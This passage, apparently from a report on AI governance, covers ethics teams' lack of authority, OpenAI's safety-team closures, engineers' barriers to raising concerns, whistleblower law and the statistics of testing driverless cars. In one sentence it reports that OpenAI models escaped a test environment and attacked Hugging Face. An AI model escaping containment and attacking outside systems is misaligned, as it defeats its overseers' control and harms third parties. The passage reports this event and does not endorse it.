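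To assess a rule that a company proposes, legislators can look at who would pay for it, whether small developers are exempt, and whether the regulator could detect a breach at that company. The company's motives do not determine whether the rule is good. In the payoff example, a sincere company and a cynical one could both ask for the penalty, because both would be better off if everyone kept the safeguard.

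## Why ethics teams and review boards often lack authority

A binding rule gives a company less reason to launch a flawed product, but someone there still has to notice the flaw and delay the launch. Suppose the vendor of the hiring filter has a small responsible AI team, and one of its data scientists finds the ten-point gap three weeks before launch. What happens to his objection depends on four questions. The answers below are typical of what ethics staff at technology companies have told researchers.

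| Question | Typical answer | Result for the hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise an objection? | Anyone, at least on paper | The data scientist writes to the product manager |
| Who has to answer it? | Nobody in particular | The product manager can thank him and carry on |
| Who can delay the launch? | The product manager or an executive | The data scientist has to persuade one of them |
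| Who controls the money and the engineers' time? | The product manager | The money for a fix comes from the project that the fix would delay |

The data scientist could get a friendly hearing from everyone and still change nothing.

### Advice, vetoes and ownership

If the responsible AI team can only advise, the product manager may read its report and launch anyway. Outside auditors have this problem too. Ali, Christin and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. If the team has a veto, the filter cannot go on sale until the team agrees. Owning the decision differs from both, because the owner has to make it and answer for the consequences. The product manager usually owns the launch, but quite possibly nobody owns the fairness of the filter.

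Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the power to warn, audit or recommend does not alone amount to control. By their definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference, and if they are accountable for failing to do so. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on military AI, likewise argues that limiting how people use a technology requires veto power, and points to bioethics as a field that has it. Under American rules for federally funded medical research, for example, a university's managers may cancel a study that its ethics board has approved, but they may not go ahead with one that the board has rejected.

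A veto has drawbacks, though. If the team can use it only at launch, the company will by then have chosen managers' ratings as its proxy and promised the filter to customers. A team with a veto but no engineers can block the filter but not repair it. A reviewer who is blamed for every harm but never for a delay also has reason to block products that would do more good than harm. A filter with a ten-point gap might still be fairer than the recruiters it would assist. A company can therefore have honest reasons for not giving a small team the final decision.

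### What ethics staff described in 2019 and 2022

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when few companies had staff for responsible AI work. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered outside their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was already on its way to release.

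One of the volunteers, a data scientist, had seen ethical concerns but said that "more senior people are making the decisions". Several others thought colleagues listened to them only because they were senior. Some staff had no formal way to raise objections, so they found informal ones. One sent screenshots of a system's bad results to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. That question probably works better for problems that would make a good news story than for a gap in error rates.

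Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that could not be overruled. This recommendation reflects what people in the field who had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI wanted, and the workshop did not test whether such a veto would work.

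In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found that product teams were mostly friendly towards ethics staff, but that ethics staff could not order a change before a launch. Product managers decided whether there was time to test for fairness or money to replace a faulty dataset, and they worked to launch dates that senior managers had set with investors in mind. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when even a sympathetic product manager might have no time to act on it.

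Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This makes sense when the unfairness is also a defect that customers notice, as when speech recognition fails for people with certain accents. It is less likely to help with the hiring filter, because the employer who buys it never meets the qualified women it rejects.

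People who objected also bore the burden of proof. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are a particular problem for people without formal authority, because each one can end the personal relationships they depend on.

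Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that a small team could not audit every product. His confidence in the company's ordinary checks may have been misplaced, since academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms, but he was right about the workload. A team of four reviewers who each spend two weeks on a launch and work 46 weeks a year could review 92 launches a year. If the company had 400, it would have to release the other 308 without a review or make them wait. Even if the team has a veto, much of the power lies with whoever decides which launches it examines.

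Neither study shows how common these problems were. Both teams found many of their participants through referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Some of those who declined had signed non-disclosure agreements. Ali and colleagues also interviewed few product managers, who might have described reasonable objections to an ethics team's advice.

### What has changed since

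In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe firms that have added responsible AI steering committees, cross-department oversight boards and mandatory checklists, and some that require a product to meet a risk threshold before release. These measures are closer to a veto than anything most of the 2019 interviewees had.

Ethics teams have long been short of people and time. Most of the 161 studies, both old and recent, report that responsible AI is a low priority, and this shows in how companies hire. Senior staff who could hire for responsible AI tend to hire for product development instead. Specialist posts are often insecure, and the people in them burn out from doing work beyond their official roles. They usually have to work within a product team's schedule and budget, so they may check a model for bias only superficially. Managers often resist work that would cost money or delay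 a launch. The problem seems to be worst at start-ups, which rarely have a dedicated team.

Deng and colleagues see some improvement in studies from 2024 and 2025, as companies have created more dedicated posts for responsible AI, but these teams remain much smaller than the teams whose work they review.

An objection can also go unaddressed without anyone opposing it, because nobody is responsible for acting on it. Öykü Işık and Ankita Goswami interviewed more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives for their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and found that responsibility was "widely shared but rarely owned". In some companies, the team that built a model also assessed its fairness. One compliance officer described a checklist that engineers and compliance staff went through without independent verification. Some companies set up governance boards that faded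 away because their members had other jobs. Even where staff knew how to test for bias, they often lacked the influence to slow or stop a project.

Some companies had found partial remedies. A financial services firm appointed an ethics lead for each project because "if it's everyone's job, it's no one's job". A health-care analytics company built its ethics checklist into its software release process, so a model could not go into use until the team had completed the list. Product managers under time pressure cannot skip such a check, but someone still has to judge whether the answers are adequate. Işık and Goswami reported what managers thought of these measures but did not test whether the products became fairer.

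The type of job on offer has apparently changed too. Donig, a research fellow at the non-profit All Tech Is Human, reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethics positions, such as AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Technical jobs in compliance and regulation reached 66%. She adds that the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary advisory contracts, and sees a retreat from asking what companies should build towards carrying out requirements set by others.

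These percentages are uncertain because Donig does not explain where the jobs data came from, how many jobs there were or how she classified them. The number of ethics jobs could even have risen. If there were 100 responsible tech jobs in 2021 and 1,000 in 2025, ethics jobs would have grown from 58 to 80 while their share fell from 58% to 8%. Companies may also have given the same work a new title. And a compliance officer may have more authority than an ethicist, since "this would break the law" is harder to ignore than "this would be unfair". Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used the threat of regulation to win support from their managers. Replacing ethics jobs with compliance jobs does the most harm where there is no legal standard, and there mostly isn't one for how large a gap between men and women a hiring filter may have.

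### OpenAI's safety teams

Several technology companies have closed ethics teams. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept the office that wrote its responsible AI policies, so it lost people who had helped designers apply those policies. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to generative AI.

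OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes how it divided the work among three groups: Safety Systems for the safe release of models, Superalignment for AI that surpasses people, and Preparedness for risk assessments. It later added other teams. Some of them dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI has closed three teams since 2024 and, according to a report it disputes, a fourth:

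| Team | Purpose | Closed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI more capable than people | May 2024 | OpenAI wanted to integrate the work more deeply into its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Its leader left to do independent work, and OpenAI moved the staff to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone | Early 2026 | OpenAI confirmed that the staff had moved to other roles |
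| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design safeguards | Reportedly July 2026 | OpenAI denies closing it and describes closer integration of safety and model development |

The closures were not equally important. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Mission Alignment had only seven employees and describes it as promoting the company's mission, whereas Ropek's (2026) *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes an OpenAI description of the team's work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Closing a team that promotes the mission would matter much less than closing one that tests models.

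OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a public mandate can mean little without control of resources. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That summer Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety, although he had no inside knowledge of its leaders' decisions. Fortune also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the dangers overhyped. Someone who agreed with them could have considered a smaller safety team a reasonable use of money.

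OpenAI's Preparedness team was set up to handle the more immediate question of whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. It also changed leaders repeatedly. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job within a year or so. Its last leader, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and had been in the job for about five months when the team ended.

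In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that the safety organisation had come under a research leader, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left, having been in the job for less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

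The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

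OpenAI does not dispute that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

### Whether to spread safety work across product teams

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There are good arguments for integration. People who work beside the engineers can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a central team may hear of it just before launch. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when they joined a project early. Colleagues can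 also send warnings to a central team and then forget about them. The new arrangement did not prevent OpenAI from slowing down its next model in early August, after it found that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company classed as critical. However, OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision.

Critics worry that a safety specialist inside a product team may lack independence, because they may answer to a manager who wants to launch. Specialists in separate teams may also miss a danger that arises from a combination of abilities, such as when a model is fairly good at both hacking and working unsupervised. Regulators and journalists find it easier to question one named team than several people whose names they don't know. Calcalist reports that some OpenAI employees were anxious about whether the company was attentive enough.

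Whom the specialists report to probably matters more than where they sit. A company could place them with the engineers but have their pay set by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. OpenAI's arrangement partly achieves this separation, because the research leaders report to a head of safety. But since July the head of safety has reported to an executive who is also responsible for research, and outsiders cannot tell whether either of them could stop a release alone.

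Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders accepted or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the result. The Preparedness team supplied much of the evidence but had no veto, so The Next Web probably overstates the team's power when it writes that a named team "owned" the decision that a model was too dangerous under the old structure. If OpenAI has weakened the team, the main risk is that its leaders will get worse advice, or advice that is easier to ignore.

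### Outside councils and internal approval

Outside advisers may have even less power than a company's employees. In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise on AI ethics, with four meetings planned that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met. The dispute was about membership, but Google had given the council no power over products, so it could not have delayed a launch whoever its members were.

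Reviewers with the power to reject a policy can still approve a bad one. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

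It is unclear from the approvals whether the reviewers overlooked the passages or accepted them. Reviewers can easily miss a few lines in such a long document, especially when each department can assume that another has checked the difficult parts. But Meta had written these lines down as examples of acceptable behaviour, so it did not need a sophisticated test to find the problem. The case suggests that the seniority of the people who sign a review is a poor guide to its quality.

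NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of new features. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an immediate decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm for itself that it had met them. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. However, documents seen by NPR showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

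If software handled 90% of the 400 launches, the four overworked reviewers would have only 40 left, fewer than half of what they can manage, and could examine each one properly. But the software would rely on information from the product team. If the questionnaire for the hiring filter did not ask about error rates for men and women, no human reviewer would learn of the ten-point gap. Whoever wrote the questions and decided what counts as low risk would then hold most of the power to stop a launch.

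### How to tell whether a veto is real

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to say publicly who can stop a launch. They would accept an answer only if it names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement began, includes a number that someone else can check, and describes a stop that the company has used or tested in front of an independent observer. They also want companies that have never stopped anything to admit it.

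The number of stopped launches would be a poor measure by itself, since a company could raise it by blocking trivial products. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them more informative. The filter's vendor might report that staff challenged 20 launches last year, that eight changed as a result and that one did not go ahead. Even these figures would need interpretation, because if staff challenged only two launches, the products might have been good, or people might have been afraid to speak up.

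The main evidence is a collection of fifty older safeguards from other fields, such as the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a badly fitted door is easy to recognise and stopping the line for a few minutes is far less disruptive than delaying an AI model for weeks over a danger that experts dispute. Nobody has yet shown that publishing such answers improves an AI company's decisions.

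Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies record each important decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would include the evidence, any challenge, who made the decision and whether the company could still reverse it. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that left out the names of the people who objected. The data scientist would have more power than an adviser, but he still couldn't veto the launch. The product manager could release the filter with its ten-point gap, but she would first have to sign a written explanation of why she was overriding his warning.

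## How workplace and professional culture keeps concerns from being acted on

The data scientist who found the ten-point gap wrote to his product manager, but many engineers with similar concerns never report them. To explore why, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities for *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from patterns in the interviews instead of testing an existing hypothesis.

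According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers interviewed had ethical concerns and knew how AI could do harm, but could rarely change the outcome, whatever their experience, employer or specialism. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers readily pointed to inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards that they wanted to add but felt unable to. One interviewee considered all the concerns valid but said that "none of them get raised".

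Vlasceanu and colleagues identify five obstacles, which could affect the hiring filter like this:

| Obstacle | Possible effect on the hiring filter |
|---|---|
| Engineers work far from the people their system affects | The engineer who prepares the training data never meets an applicant |
| Companies leave ethics to tools and checklists | The toolkit produces a number, and nobody discusses what it means |
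| Leaders reward speed over rigour | The team that launches on time gets the bonus |
| Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation | After three rejected proposals, the data scientist stops making them |
| Engineers make ethical judgements without training | A programmer decides how large a gap is acceptable |

The researchers use the term "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal ethical commitment without consistently acting on it. This is close to the symbolic compliance that Deng and colleagues describe. Compliance theatre can also discourage engineers from speaking up, because a concern raised after everyone has signed the checklist looks like a complaint about finished work.

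Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem, but their interviews only partly support this. Engineers have a reason to say that they cared and that their company held them back, and interviews cannot show what they would have done with more power. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, no manager prevented engineers from correcting bias, yet most of those who received advice on how to do so did not follow it. The fifth obstacle is also partly a lack of training. Engineers probably need both the skill to recognise a problem and an employer who lets them act on it. Vlasceanu and colleagues plan to test their findings in a larger survey of engineers.

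### Three beliefs in Silicon Valley

Concerns may go unaddressed partly because of what people in the industry take for granted. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics across a company. All worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 staff and large offices in California. The researchers also observed the industry directly and attended meetings of ethics owners. They found that the commitment to ethics was in tension with three older beliefs, which could absorb it.

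One obstacle is meritocracy, which DataEthics.eu's *Ethics in Silicon Valley* describes as the view that power should go to the most skilled and best qualified. In a technology company, this easily becomes an assumption that the best engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves. A team building a hiring filter might see no need to consult a discrimination lawyer or people who have returned to work after raising children. An ethics owner at a social media company told Metcalf and colleagues that his job was explicitly to work against this tendency. When his team met outside researchers, it spent much more time asking questions than presenting its own ideas.

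Another is technological solutionism, the belief that technology can solve broad social problems. A team that believes this will respond to the ten-point gap by adjusting the model and may never ask whether the employer should use software to rank applicants at all.

Market fundamentalism means letting the market set the limits of what a company can do, so a fix is acceptable if customers will pay for it or it prevents an expensive scandal. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". Interviewees also described companies that grew very large under pressure from investors before they discussed ethics. By then, the discussion was about avoiding risk.

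These beliefs influence even the people whose job is to challenge them. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics owners discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual staff reviews, which reward launches, revenue and clicks. This is sensible, since employees notice what their employer rewards. But a concern then has to be quantified before it counts, and the most serious concerns may be the hardest to quantify.

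Each belief is partly true. Skilled engineers find faults that outsiders miss, and a technical change greatly reduced the bias in the health-care software. The beliefs do most harm when people use them to end a discussion. Metcalf and colleagues did not measure how many people in the industry hold them, and attitudes may have changed since 2019. One engineer told them that most people in technology "are not yet moved by ethics", but all the engineers in the Manchester study had ethical concerns.

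### What researchers and students learn to value

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019, and noted the reasons given in each for valuing the work. The usual reasons were performance, efficiency, novelty and good results on new data. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

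A mathematical paper on faster training may have no obvious victims, and its authors may worry about harms they never mention in print. The figures are also old. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, so the 1% does not describe papers published today. This request does not guarantee good statements, though. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, and the researchers among them reported that ethics statements were hard to write because they had to deal with several ethical considerations at once and lacked precise guidance.

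Engineers may learn similar priorities while they are students. Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, describes a study of 326 engineering students at four American colleges. During their degrees, the students became less concerned about their ethical responsibilities and the public consequences of technology, and their concern did not recover when they started work. The study dates from 2014, before most current AI engineers had trained. ASEE Prism's *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021) reports a pilot survey in which half of the employed American engineers agreed that "raising concerns about diversity undermines one's credibility as an engineer". Engineers who expect to lose credibility have a reason to leave a concern for someone else to raise, and most AI projects involve other people who could raise it.

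### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), using the political theorist Dennis Thompson's term "many hands". When many people contribute to a harmful result, there may be no single person who both caused it and could have foreseen it. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing and poor safety analysis all contributed. Nissenbaum still wanted companies to be liable for harm from their software, even if nobody could prove that they had been careless.

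Dividing responsibility among several people can also make a warning less likely. Suppose an engineer who is solely responsible for the hiring filter's fairness would report a problem 60% of the time. Now suppose five engineers share the responsibility and each, expecting another to speak, would report it only 15% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, slightly lower than with one engineer.

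The work on an AI system may also be split among several companies. A laboratory trains a language model, a vendor turns it into a hiring filter, another firm builds the filter into a personnel system, and an employer chooses the cut-off score for applicants. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers who worked in such chains. Many thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility, and belonged to someone earlier or later in the chain. In the hiring example, the laboratory can say it doesn't know how customers will use the model, the vendor can say it didn't train the model, and the employer can say it trusted the vendor.

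Sometimes the engineer really does lack control. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* uses the term "dual-use agency gap" for the situation of researchers who may feel responsible when their civilian work ends up in military or surveillance systems, but often have no institutional means of influencing those uses. However, people who don't control the final product still have some duties. The laboratory cannot choose the employer's cut-off, but it can test its model for bias and publish the results, and the vendor can refuse to sell to employers who drop human review.

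*Excuses, excuses* (2025) challenges the idea that individuals are excused from responsibility when many people contribute to a system. It draws on earlier studies in which developers discussed their own responsibility, and finds that they see themselves as responsible for more than their job description. However, they lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices, and many have employers who make it hard to act on their values. A doctor who is unsure about a treatment can consult colleagues who share the same duties, but the engineers a data scientist can ask are working to the same launch date and may be hoping for the same bonus.

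### What it costs to object

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It’s about power*, asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, leaving them to decide what counted as ethical. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The systems included drones, spam tools and workplace tracking as well as AI. Engineers found it harder to resolve a concern that called more of the company's business into question:

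| Subject of the concern | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for lifting cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that would have denied some people insurance | The client didn't care, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected was helping government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because the product was already in use |
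| The company's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in asking the founders to close their business |

The data scientist might therefore do better to call the ten-point gap a bug than an injustice. One interviewee, who was worried about software that identifies people by their faces, similarly told his managers that the team was too small to build it. They agreed to an easier project, which only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. But managers who accept such an argument have not accepted the ethical objection, so they could return to the original plan once they have hired more people.

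Managers who sympathised with a concern did not always act on it. An engineer who objected to tracking employees through their own phones proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager agreed with him about privacy but rejected the solution as too much work.

Some engineers refused to do work they objected to. One feared that a rushed hospital update would endanger patients. He told a manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it, and management reconsidered. Others deliberately worked slowly or badly, which may delay a harmful product but also hides the objection from anyone who might have acted on it.

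Whether engineers could object often depended on their finances. Those with savings, no debts or no children found it easier, and one had recently inherited life insurance money. Immigrants on American H-1B work visas also risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. An engineer in the aid sector said a director had warned them that it was a small field and that their career in it was "pretty much over". Several interviewees described anxiety or depression, and one had vomited in the car park before work.

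Both hostile and friendly managers discouraged people from raising concerns. Some respondents found it harder to object because the boss was pleasant or the owners had tried to bond with them. One interviewee found objecting easier when he worked remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Managers who are proud of their company's friendly atmosphere could therefore hear fewer concerns than they expect.

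Widder and colleagues looked for people who had experienced ethical concerns, so their results cannot show how common these experiences are. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by the firm Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in the company, which matches the reasons given in Widder and colleagues' interviews. However, the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people are hiding a serious danger.

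Resigning may not stop the project either. One respondent turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. The respondent later thought it might have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly. In a few cases the person who left was hard to replace, and the project probably ended.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, which would make it harder to replace them with someone more compliant. The profession would set technical and ethical standards and police its own members. The proposal is broader than Mittelstadt's earlier suggestion of licences for developers of high-risk systems. The data scientist could tell his product manager that approving the filter would put his licence at risk, and any licensed replacement would have to give the same answer.

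This would work only if the profession had a standard for how large a gap is too large, and companies could not move the work to unlicensed people. It would also give engineers more power over everyone else. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values and ideology differ significantly from those of the wider public. A profession that polices itself could therefore block products that most people want, or approve ones they would reject, unless outsiders had a say in its standards.

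Engineers can also object together. A company can dismiss one person more easily than 200. Google made its 2018 promise about weapons after thousands of employees protested. But only one of the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed raised the idea of a union, and that person had tried to organise one alone.

### Silence agreements and whistleblower laws

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

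Such a threat can silence former staff even if it is never carried out. Outsiders may also mistake that silence for a sign that the former staff saw nothing wrong.

Shares can discourage criticism even without an agreement, because employees usually earn them only after staying for a certain time, and public alarm could lower their value. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received his first shares. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. Giving up the shares made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise their value.

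Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So at least one senior employee felt able to speak bluntly while keeping his job. But both men were talking about AI in general. An employee may find it much harder to reveal that a particular product failed a test, since that could expose the company to lawsuits and would probably involve confidential information.

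California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to people who report that kind of information. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable grounds for the report but does not have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to their directors and officers. The monthly updates address one of the complaints in the Manchester study by requiring someone to respond.

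The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to a journalist or on social media. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased hiring filter would not qualify, so the data scientist would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law might protect him for reporting the filter if he reasonably believes it is illegal, but not if he only thinks it is unfair.

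### Differences between countries

An engineer's legal protection depends heavily on the country. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. In Germany, a company with more than ten staff can generally dismiss an employee who has worked there for more than six months only for reasons the law recognises. German companies with an elected works council also need its approval for their guidelines on selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. The council can therefore raise concerns about a hiring filter with management, instead of one employee having to take the risk of doing so alone.

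Norwegian law goes further by barring employers from retaliating against employees who report breaches of their company's written ethical guidelines or of widely accepted ethical norms. If the vendor of the hiring filter were Norwegian and had published a fairness principle, the data scientist could report a breach of it even if the filter were legal. China has relied more on formal review. Since December 2023, companies and universities that do AI research in ethically sensitive fields have had to set up ethics review committees. These committees belong to the organisations whose work they review, so their members could face the same pressures as an internal ethics team.

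These rules change the consequences of objecting, but they do not prove that German or Norwegian engineers object more often than American ones. People may not know their rights, and being passed over for promotion is harder to challenge in court than being dismissed.

The survey by Baldwin and colleagues is one of the broader comparisons of AI workers. They recruited participants in August and September 2024 through online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Reported familiarity with ethical principles varied by location and was generally higher among women, researchers, people in oversight roles, and staff of government bodies and medium-sized companies. The best predictor was familiarity with AI regulation, particularly the EU's AI Act. People may learn about ethics from the law, or those interested in ethics may read about the law.

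The sample spans 43 countries, but of the 411 people who gave their location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe and only 16 in Asia. That averages fewer than ten people per country, far too few to describe engineers in Norway or China. Participants recruited through Prolific also had to speak fluent English and use AI tools at least once a week.

Other research has the same imbalance. Almost nine in ten of the engineers Widder and colleagues surveyed lived in North America or Europe, and the three beliefs come from companies with offices in California. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 45% of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. A Chinese engineer may keep quiet for reasons that interviews in California cannot reveal, such as a different relationship between employers and the state. National averages could also mislead. Baldwin and colleagues found that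 familiarity with ethical principles varied more among people in the same role than between roles, so two product managers may differ more from each other than a typical product manager does from a typical programmer.

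## Why autonomous systems are hard to prove safe and to supervise

The vendor of the hiring filter can measure its ten-point gap because the filter wrongly rejects many people in a single test. A driverless car's worst failures are much rarer. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A car that killed people twice as often could still go tens of millions of miles without a death, so a test record with no deaths may be very weak evidence that the car is safe.

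### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, starts with the easiest case, in which nobody dies during the test.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of completing n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A dangerous car could manage this by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. For a confidence level C of 95%, the chance of a lucky run should be no more than 1 − C, or 5%. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

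n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the formula becomes:

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

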